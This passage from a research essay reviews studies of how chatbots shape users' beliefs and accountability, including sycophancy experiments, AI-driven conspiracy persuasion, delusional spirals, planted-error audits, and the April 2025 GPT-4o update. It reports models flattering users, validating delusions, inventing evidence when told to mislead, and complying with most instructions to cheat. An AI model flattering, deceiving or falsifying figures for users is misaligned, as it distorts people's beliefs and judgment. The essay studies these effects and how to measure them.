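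Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation made people enjoy the chatbot. A developer who removed only the validation would therefore probably make the chatbot less enjoyable without much reducing the distortion of users' beliefs. Users would not have reported this distortion, because they considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased.

A user's attitude can become more extreme even as the user becomes better informed. Evidence of distortion would be stronger if a chatbot made supporters of gun control more confident that it reduces deaths and opponents more confident that it does not, because at least one group must then be moving away from the truth.

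### Who was in the right?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how sycophantic advice affects people's view of their own conduct. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to either endorse or disapprove of what they had done. People whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or take other steps to repair the relationship (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75).

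In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 for willingness to repair. Cheng and colleagues also looked at what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% apologized or admitted fault after non-sycophantic advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not protect them, and people trusted the sycophantic replies more.

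The imagined quarrels came from a Reddit forum whose users had agreed that the person was in the wrong, so there was at least an outside verdict to compare participants' beliefs with. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault. Some participants may have been right, in which case the disapproving chatbot distorted their judgment.

The experiments had no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from endorsement making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them contrite. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did have a neutral version and found no significant effect of sycophancy on intellectual humility.

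Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions immediately after the advice. Researchers could follow up two weeks later to ask participants whether they had apologized, and preferably ask the other person too.

### Equal persuasion, unequal accuracy

A misleading system can change minds as effectively as an accurate one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a language model that argued for it or against it. In the experiment with the standard version of GPT-4o (814 people), belief fell by 12.9 points out of 100 when the model argued against the theory and rose by 11.9 when it argued for it. The difference in size between these two effects was not statistically significant.

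An AI fact-checker rated the accuracy of the model's claims at 87.0 out of 100 when it argued against the theories and 67.5 when it argued for them. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The two versions would have scored about equally in a study that measured only how far opinions moved. User ratings would have favoured the misleading version, which people thought gave stronger arguments and more new information.

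Researchers need to measure what users conclude as well as check each claim, because a conversation can distort beliefs even when its claims are accurate. In the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory still rose by 11.5 points. Selecting which facts to present can produce this effect. Suppose there are ten equally strong facts about a theory, five for it and five against, and each doubles or halves the odds that it is true. If a person starts at 50% and hears all ten, they stay at 50%. If they hear only the five in favour and take them for a fair sample, they reach odds of 32 to 1, or 97%, even though every fact they heard was true.

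Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When assigned to argue for conspiracy theories, it then raised belief by 4.6 points, less than before, partly because it often ended up arguing against them. Its effect when assigned to argue against them hardly changed. The researchers also allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. These experiments show what models can do when told to mislead, but they don't measure how often models mislead ordinary users.

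Models can also become less accurate when nobody asks them to deceive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments compared the opinions of people who had talked with a persuasive model and people who had not. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

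The false claims were probably a by-product and not the source of the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. The number of claims seemed to matter instead. A developer who rewarded a model for changing minds might therefore get a less accurate model, and the opinion data would not show the drop in accuracy.

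### Correcting false beliefs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used the same kind of conversation to correct people who already believed a conspiracy theory. Their two experiments included 2,193 Americans. In the second, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100 after the AI offered counter-evidence. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated. Among people who began on the "true" side of the scale, 23% of those given counter-evidence finished on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of the comparison group.

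The first experiment changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points. An AI told to inform people instead of persuading them lowered belief by about as much (11.6 points), and telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no significant difference. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered belief by only 3.8 points.

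AI thus seems to change people's beliefs mainly through facts, or what look like facts, both when it corrects them and when it misleads them. I think this is a strong argument against treating persuasiveness itself as the failure, because making a model less persuasive across the board would weaken its corrections along with its distortions. It would be better to target false claims and one-sided selection of facts, then check whether users' beliefs become more accurate.

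### Returning weeks later

A belief that lasts ten minutes does little harm, and people asked right after a conversation may partly be repeating what they just read. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in one of their experiments again after a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, or roughly 3 to 4 points out of about 9.

A single follow-up can't show whether an effect will keep fading. Suppose 40% of it remains after a month. If it keeps fading at the same rate, about 6% will remain after three months, but if the people who still hold the new opinion have settled on it, 40% will remain. A second follow-up could distinguish these two cases. It should measure confidence as well as accuracy, since people may forget an argument and stay just as sure of its conclusion.

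Two systems that had equal effects on the first day could also differ later, if the effects of accurate information outlast those of misleading information or the reverse. *Just the Facts* can't show whether this happens, because its experiments measured belief only immediately afterwards. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that an immediate second AI conversation correcting the false claims more than undid the harm, leaving belief 3.2 points below its starting level in the GPT-4o experiment. A correction a month later might work less well, because by then a person may have repeated the theory to friends or found other reasons to believe it.

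All these figures describe the effect of one or two conversations. Someone who returns to the same chatbot every day may hear the argument again before its effect has faded, so a study of sustained use has to keep measuring beliefs while use continues.

### Severe delusions

During long exchanges with a chatbot, some people have become convinced that it is conscious or that their conversations have divine significance. These cases differ from a ten-point shift on a scale, and researchers know about them mainly from case reports, medical records and chat logs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites the Human Line Project's count of almost 300 cases. That count can't be converted to a rate because nobody knows how many users the cases came from.

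In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 (0.013%) whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis (a loss of touch with reality). For 17 of them, it was their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new ones in only three previously healthy patients. The true number may well be higher, because clinicians do not routinely ask about AI.

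OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania does not measure how many users' beliefs have been distorted by AI, because it includes people who would have been ill anyway.

Individual cases show how hard it is to establish whether the delusions or the chatbot use came first. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice during a drug-induced episode. A chatbot could worsen or prolong such an illness without having started it. But as the review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes, such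 reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

Chat logs also show what the systems wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) identifies chatbots' encouragement of users' grandeur, affectionate language and misconceptions about AI sentience as typical features, and links relationship themes to extremely long conversations. However, all its participants had been harmed, and other people may have had similar conversations and stayed well.

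*DelusionEval* (2026) turns transcripts from 18 such users into 677 conversation histories and tests how other models continue them. It finds that current chatbots still show behaviours associated with these spirals, which is a good reason to change the models. But it evaluates only what models say, so it can't establish how many delusions a better score would prevent.

A theoretical argument also supports sycophancy as a possible cause. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* simulates a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Restricting the simulated chatbot to facts reduced spiralling but did not eliminate it. So even a rational user can spiral, but a simulation can't establish that real people do.

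### What could show causation

A small trial would almost certainly miss rare effects such as delusions. If one user in 10,000 developed a delusion, a trial of 1,000 people would probably include no cases. It would also be wrong to give vulnerable people a chatbot designed to validate their delusions.

Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of people already in treatment for psychosis to an assistant that questions delusional claims, while the other half continued with whatever they normally use. Clinicians who did not know which assistant each patient had would record relapses and how firmly patients held their delusions. If the group with the new assistant did better, ordinary chatbots' replies may plausibly have contributed to the other group's worse outcomes, though the new assistant might also have helped in some other way, such as by encouraging patients to take their medication.

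To study new cases in the general population, a developer could release a safeguard to a random subset of its users first. The developer would need health outcomes from outside the chat, because a user who stops writing may have recovered, lost interest or been hospitalized.

Without randomization, researchers could use dated logs and accounts from relatives and doctors to find out whether heavy chatbot use began before the first symptoms. If it usually began afterwards, chatbots would be an unlikely cause of the initial illness. If it usually began before, the case that chatbots were a cause would be stronger but not conclusive, since early psychosis can disturb sleep and lead people to use a chatbot at night before anyone notices they are ill.

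Sudden changes to a model offer another test. If sycophancy causes delusions, new cases should fall after a developer withdraws a flattering version, and fall more among that version's users than among users of other chatbots. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of their 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but this is weak evidence without such a comparison, because chatbot use was growing over the same period and clinicians were probably becoming more likely to record it.

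## Testing whether people still check the work and answer for it

A person can hold accurate beliefs and still approve AI-written work without reading it. If the work is sound, nobody notices. To measure accountability, researchers therefore have to observe what people do with the work, and some of it has to be wrong.

Accountability has several parts, and people can keep some while losing others.

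| Part | How to observe it | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting | Log which source documents the person opened, and for how long | An open document may be unread |
| Catching errors | Count how many known errors the person reports | Someone who objects to everything catches them all |
| Overriding | Count how often the person replaces a wrong answer with a right one | They may have guessed |
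| Explaining | Ask for the reasons behind a decision, without AI | People can invent a good reason afterwards |
| Disclosing | Compare what the person says about AI use with usage records | The records omit other tools |
| Accepting blame | See whether the person corrects a mistake and tells those it affected | They may do so only because a manager is watching |

An approval click proves none of these. Daniel, the manager who copies a chatbot's suggestions, approved a decision he could not explain. When someone signs a decision, the organization knows whom to blame, but the signer may not have understood the decision or been able to change it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter standard, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. A clerk who has to approve 400 decisions a day and can't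 reject any would not meet this standard, even though his name is on all of them.

Code recorded as reviewed may not have been checked by a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that others can review before accepting. About 71% of the pull requests written by AI agents had a recorded review. Of those, 58% had reviews only from AI agents, and 8% had reviews only from humans. Among reviewed pull requests written by humans, 53% had reviews only from agents. But people can read a change without leaving a comment, so the records may miss some human checking.

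### A planted-error audit

The most direct test is to put known errors into realistic work and see who finds them. Suppose an insurer's staff approve claim assessments drafted by an AI. An audit could work like this:

1. Researchers collect some finished assessments. Two experienced assessors independently work out the right answer for each one from the original documents, and the researchers keep this verified version.
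2. The researchers change one thing in a few of the assessments, such as raising a payment above the policy's limit. They confirm that a careful reader could find the error from the file.
3. They randomly assign staff to different forms of assistance. One group might see the AI's recommendation, and another only the relevant passages of the policy.
4. They mix the altered assessments into the ordinary queue and block any payment that depends on them.
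5. They record what each person opened, how long they spent actively reading, whether they reported the planted error, and whether they objected to anything that was correct.
6. They ask each person to explain a few decisions without AI and to say what part the AI played.
7. They tell participants about the planted errors, restore the verified versions and check that no altered assessment has left the system.

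*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which sets out a similar procedure for scientific work, also compares neutral instructions with an explicit instruction to audit. This helps separate the ability to find errors from the habit of looking for them. If 90% of staff find the error when told to look for one, but only 55% do when told to process the claim as usual, most of those who missed it could have found it.

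Making convincing errors by hand is slow. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) automated this for a programming course with 917 students. Whenever the AI assistant wrote code that passed hidden tests, the same model proposed five faulty versions, and the platform showed the student the first one that ran but failed the tests. If none qualified, the student saw the correct code. The study measured how students repair faulty code more than whether they check it unprompted, because the teachers had warned them to expect mistakes and the platform reported failed tests.

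Most assessments in the audit should be correct, since an employee who rejected every claim would catch every planted error without doing any useful checking. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes research that divides appropriate reliance into telling good advice from bad and acting on that judgment. The form of assistance can affect both. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested different ways of showing people an AI fact-checker's output on items where the AI was unsure. Showing only the evidence it had found raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on items the AI had judged correctly and did not detectably lower it on items the AI had judged wrongly. Other presentations helped more when the AI was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so they produced no overall gain.

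### How many planted errors

Suppose the insurer's staff catch 70% of planted errors with the current assistant, and the insurer wants to be able to detect a drop to 55% with a new one. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold, the audit needs about 160 independent observations per arm.

The observations are independent if each person reviews only one planted error. If each person reviews five, a careful employee may catch all of them and a careless one none, so the audit learns less than it would from five different people. The required number of observations grows by a factor of

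1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of planted errors per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With five errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. The audit then needs 288 observations per arm, which 58 people could supply.

Treating related observations as independent can produce a false finding. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on eight cases and reports that a result about planted defects disappeared after a correction for this dependence.

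Planted errors also have to be rare. If the AI makes mistakes in 2% of assessments and researchers add errors to another 10%, staff may notice the change and become more careful. If researchers plant one error per hundred assessments, someone who handles 40 assessments a day would see about two planted errors a week, so collecting five observations from each person would take about two and a half weeks.

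### Wrong advice in the laboratory

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people tried to solve puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Many could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it either right or confidently wrong on each puzzle. In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. Access also raised people's confidence by about 12 points, although around half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

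Wrong AI advice can also mislead professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop on those was about 28 points.

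The trial had no group without AI, so some of this gap may come from not getting good advice rather than from following bad advice. In the puzzle experiment, the gap between right and wrong advice was 39.5 points, of which about 25 were a gain from right advice and only 14 were a loss from wrong advice.

Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The 30% error rate could be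 far higher than that of a product in use, so the study measures how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions, not how often AI misleads them in practice.

People may defer to AI even more when the work is harder to check than a single image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

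Incentives and feedback help people reject wrong advice. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Few workplaces can give feedback that quickly. An error in a contract, for example, may take years to surface.

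### Delegation and dishonesty

People can also use AI to avoid answering for something they know is wrong. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first main study, 597 people privately watched ten die rolls and, for each roll, earned the reported number in cents, from 1 to 6. They were randomly assigned to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

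| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person reported the rolls | 95% |
| The machine followed an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| The machine learned from example data the person chose | About 50% |
| The machine followed a dial running from accuracy to profit | About 15% |

A second study let people choose whether to delegate, and the results were similar among those who did. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without spelling it out. Another possible reason for the result with the dial is that a profit setting can look like permission to use it. The result held when the researchers changed the labels, but the new labels still offered profit as an option.

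When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment on tax, where cheating took money from the Red Cross, people intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%, a small difference. The agents differed much more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. An organization that replaces a junior accountant with an AI agent may therefore lose someone who would have refused to falsify a figure.

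The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and current ones may refuse more often. But the effect of the dial came from the people using it, so a more honest model would not necessarily remove their wish to cheat. A developer could test this in its own product by showing a random half of users a plain description of what an agent is about to do and asking them to confirm it. If many of them cancel, users in the other half are probably getting results they would not have asked for openly.

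These experiments measured what people requested, not whether they accepted blame. Researchers could test this by telling reviewers about an error they had approved, asking them to divide responsibility between themselves, the AI and their employer, and recording who spends unpaid time fixing the error.

### Checking inside organizations

Laboratory studies usually test one person's response to one answer. An organization may also have second reviewers, automated tests and customers who complain. Suppose reviewers miss 45% of errors and automated tests miss 20%. If their misses are independent, only 9% of errors get past both. If the tests miss only errors that the reviewers also miss, 20% get past both. An audit of an organization should therefore follow planted errors through every stage and stop them just before release.

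Most of the available field evidence comes from software, and it suggests that human review is getting lighter. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a company that aimed to double accepted pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company came close to its target after ten months. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

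Developers later reversed or fixed about the same share of changes as before, so lighter human review may have done little harm, perhaps because automated reviewers caught the errors. However, the number of changes doubled, so the same rate means about twice as many reversals, and some faults, such as security holes, can go unnoticed for years. The company also did not assign AI use at random.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's first and most recent reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

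Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a justified rise in trust, because reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. That inference is weak because, if the code improved, a reviewer who read every line would find less to comment on, and a sensible reviewer might also decide to read less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality.

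Other evidence points towards more scrutiny. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Some projects have also introduced rules on disclosure and human involvement. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports more disclosure of AI use in projects with such rules, though conscientious projects may be more likely to adopt them.

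In medicine, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in real consultations. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, but could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't establish that the doctors would have caught a serious mistake, because the notes would also be similar if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed.

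### When less checking is sensible

Checking takes time, and a person who checks everything wastes much of it if the AI is nearly always right. A check is worth making when

e × d × L > c

where e is the probability of an error, d is the probability that the check finds it, L is the loss if it gets through, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a check costs the insurer £10 in staff time and finds 70% of errors, and an undetected error costs £400. If 5% of assessments contain an error, a check saves £14 on average and is worth making. If the AI improves and only 2% contain one, a check saves £5.60 and isn't. But for claims where an error would cost £4,000, it still saves £56.

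Even the puzzle experiment partly supports this argument. Its figures imply that access to the chatbot would raise people's overall score if the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming people used it the same way. With a chatbot that was right half the time, people scored about 51% overall, compared with 46% without AI. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice.

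Some developers also seem to adjust their checking to the risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that accept some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of AI-written changes to tests, 41% of those that reorganized existing code, and 25% of those that fixed bugs. It is unclear whether the developers judge the risks accurately.

The argument for checking less has two weaknesses. First, people who skip a check often don't bear the loss. If a wrongly refused claim costs the customer £4,000 and the employee nothing, skipping the check may be rational for the employee and still be a failure of accountability. Second, people need to know the error rate to decide how much to check, and they can't learn it if they have stopped checking, so an update to the model could double the rate without anyone noticing.

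The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment designed to rule out sensible delegation by using a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it, and paying people for correct answers raised accuracy with AI only to 16%. Deferring to the model clearly hurt them, but it may still have been reasonable if they expected the model to be as reliable as the chatbots they normally use.

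To test whether people are checking sensibly, researchers could randomly vary the AI's error rate and how serious its mistakes are, and let people learn about both as they work. Sensible reviewers should check more when either is higher. Halfway through, the researchers could raise the error rate without announcing it. Sensible reviewers who still check a few items would notice and start checking more. Reviewers who had stopped paying attention would keep approving, and their checking would have declined with practice even while the error rate was constant.

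Settling the dispute over open-source reviewers requires a measure of code quality. Independent experts could re-examine a random sample of each reviewer's early and later approved changes, without knowing which were which. If the later changes contained no more faults than the early ones, the reviewers' growing trust was probably justified.

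## Running randomized experiments inside a live product

In most of the trials described so far, researchers paid volunteers to use or avoid AI in ways the researchers had chosen. Developers also routinely run trials on people who already use their products for their own reasons. In an A/B test, software randomly gives some users a new version and leaves the others on the current one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a new model on a small number of ChatGPT users once it looks like an improvement and has been through safety checks. OpenAI then looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they prefer, and how they use the product.

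These tests already assign users at random, and can include far more people than an academic study. But the measures OpenAI lists are about the product, not the user's life. To measure downstream outcomes, a developer could use the same software, run the test for months, and find out how the users in each group are doing.

### Assigning users and keeping them assigned

To measure how a model affects what users do later, the developer has to randomize users rather than conversations. To compare how clearly two models write summaries, it can pick a model at random for each request. But if Daniel, the manager who won't answer his team without consulting a chatbot, gets model A on Monday and model B on Tuesday, his confidence in his own judgment three months later will reflect both. If every user switched between models this way, there would be no separate groups to compare.

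Users also have to stay in the same group. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) describes how Facebook has done this since 2013 with a group that sees no ads in its main feed. When someone joins, a calculation on their user ID randomly assigns them to a group, where they stay for as long as they use Facebook. About 0.5% of users are in the group without ads. The method assigns accounts rather than people, so someone with separate accounts for work and home could end up in both groups.

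Chatbots are harder to hold constant because developers keep updating the models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists five announced changes that affected its author's use of ChatGPT in October 2025 alone. In a three-month trial, a developer can freeze both versions, which gives a clean comparison of two models that may soon be out of date. Or it can let one group receive every update and measure their combined effect.

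Logs cover everyone in the test at little cost, while surveys and behavioural tests need only a sample. A developer might invite 20,000 people from each group to fill in a validated scale at the start and again after three months, and ask a few hundred of them to do a task without AI or to review work containing planted errors.

The version of a product people use can affect whether they answer a survey about it. When Facebook asked users how much they valued the site, 3.1% of those without ads completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of those with ads. The people who respond in each group may therefore differ, even if the groups were randomly assigned. If the invitation appears only inside a chatbot, people who have given up on the chatbot will never see it. Emailing the invitation and paying people to respond would get answers from more of them.

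### Three ways to keep a comparison group

An ordinary A/B test ends when the developer releases the new version to everyone, which may be long before a slow outcome has changed. Developers can keep a comparison going in several ways.

| Design | What chance decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Who stays on the old version after everyone else has moved on | The developer has to maintain an old version, and its users miss improvements |
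| Staggered release | When each group gets the new version | The comparison with the old version ends when the last group gets the new one |
| Encouragement design | Who receives a prompt to change how they use the product | It measures the effect only on people who respond to the prompt |

A holdout is especially useful for harms that build up over many small changes. Suppose a developer makes ten updates in a year and each raises dependence by 0.01 standard deviations. A test of any one update would probably miss an effect that small, but people who had received none of the ten would differ from everyone else by 0.10 standard deviations. Statsig, which sells software for such experiments and which OpenAI later bought, lists some drawbacks in *Don’t be a Holdout holdout*. The business forgoes whatever the new features would have earned, and users are annoyed when a friend has a feature they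 don't. An AI developer would also have to pay to run an old model, and would have to end the holdout if that model turned out to have a dangerous fault.

A staggered release has a smaller downside because everyone eventually gets the new version. If four randomly assigned groups get it a month apart, the first group will have used it for three months when the last one starts. Once every group has it, researchers can still compare longer use with shorter use.

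A staggered rollout is a proper experiment only if its order is random. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied Facebook's spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005 and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health, according to Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. The order of colleges was not random, so the conclusion depends on assuming that, without Facebook, students at the early colleges would have fared like students at the later ones.

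An encouragement design suits a feature that everyone already has. The developer prompts a random group to use the feature, then compares everyone who got the prompt with everyone who did not. *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (2024) points out that simply comparing users with non-users would be confounded.

### An encouragement example

Suppose any user of a chatbot can switch on a companion voice, and the developer wants to know whether the voice affects people's satisfaction with their friendships. It shows a banner about the voice to a random half of users. Two months later, 30% of the people who saw the banner use the voice, compared with 5% of the others. Average satisfaction is 0.02 standard deviations lower in the group that saw the banner.

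This difference is called the intention-to-treat effect. It describes what showing the banner did, averaged over everyone who saw it, including the majority who ignored it. The banner changed the behaviour of only 25% of people, so if it had no effect on anyone else, the whole difference must come from them:

−0.02 / (0.30 − 0.05) = −0.08

Among the people whom the banner persuaded to use it, the voice lowered satisfaction by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. The result doesn't apply to the 5% who would have used the voice anyway. They may be the loneliest users, and the voice may affect them differently.

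Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* sets out what has to be true for this division to work:

- Chance alone decided who saw the banner.
- The banner changed how many people used the voice. The developer can check this directly.
- The banner affected satisfaction only by getting people to use the voice.
- The banner didn't put off anyone who would otherwise have used it.
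- One person's banner didn't affect another person.

The third condition is often the hardest to defend. A banner that reads "Would you like someone to talk to?" might remind people that they are lonely. If it lowered satisfaction by 0.01 among the 70% who ignored it, that would account for 0.007 of the difference. The effect of the voice among the people the banner persuaded would then be −0.013 / 0.25, or about −0.05. Spotify recommends recalculating the result under assumptions like this. It also notes that a more intrusive prompt will persuade more people but is more likely to affect them in other ways.

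Encouragement designs need a lot of people. If a developer could give the voice to everyone in one group and nobody in the other, it would need to detect a difference of 0.08. With the banner, it needs to detect a difference of 0.02. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the banner experiment needs about 16 times as many people. A large product has enough users for this, but surveying them all would be expensive.

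A developer that already suspects harm should probably reverse the prompt and encourage some people who use the voice to switch it off. This would estimate the effect on people who can be persuaded to stop, without pushing anyone towards the voice.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about a day.

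By OpenAI's account, its offline evaluations before release, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, were generally positive, including those of behaviour. Users who tried the model in the A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly raise sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

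The A/B test was unlikely to expose the sycophancy because it judged quality by the same kind of user ratings that had been used in training. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in both training and the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, adds that one version did best in A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned against releasing it.

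OpenAI also says that several changes in the update had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination. This is a reason to test the finished model as well as its parts.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to try models early. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but it is still an opinion about the product, and Sharma and colleagues' feedback data suggest that such opinions can miss false beliefs. OpenAI did not promise in either account to measure what users go on to believe or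 do.

OpenAI probably didn't need a long trial to catch the flattery, since it was visible in the replies. But the episode shows that an A/B test can favour the worse model, even when users are randomized correctly, if the developer measures the wrong outcome.

### Engagement mistaken for benefit

The same mistake could happen less noticeably with every update. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that developers probably judge A/B tests mainly by whether people keep using the product. If so, they will tend to release updates that retain users, whether by being more helpful or by agreeing with them, ending each reply with another question, or hiding uncertainty. The author has no inside knowledge of which measures decide a release, and concedes that this selection has probably had little effect on models so far because each test gives only one yes-or-no decision.

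Facebook's group without ads shows that people can use a product more without benefiting more from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered 53,083 users a randomly chosen sum, from $5 to $100, to deactivate their accounts for a month. They estimated from the answers that half of users without ads would accept $31.95, and half of users with ads would accept $31.04. The difference was not significant, and the study would probably have detected one of more than $3.18. Yet people with ads spent 9.4% less time on the site, according to Collis's presentation of *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. A team that judged the experiment by time spent would have concluded that removing ads made Facebook noticeably better for its users, even though users valued it about the same with or without ads.

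The price people ask is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because someone who has tried and failed to give up a chatbot might demand a lot of money to go without it for a month. A developer using this method should also ask people whether they have tried to cut down.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

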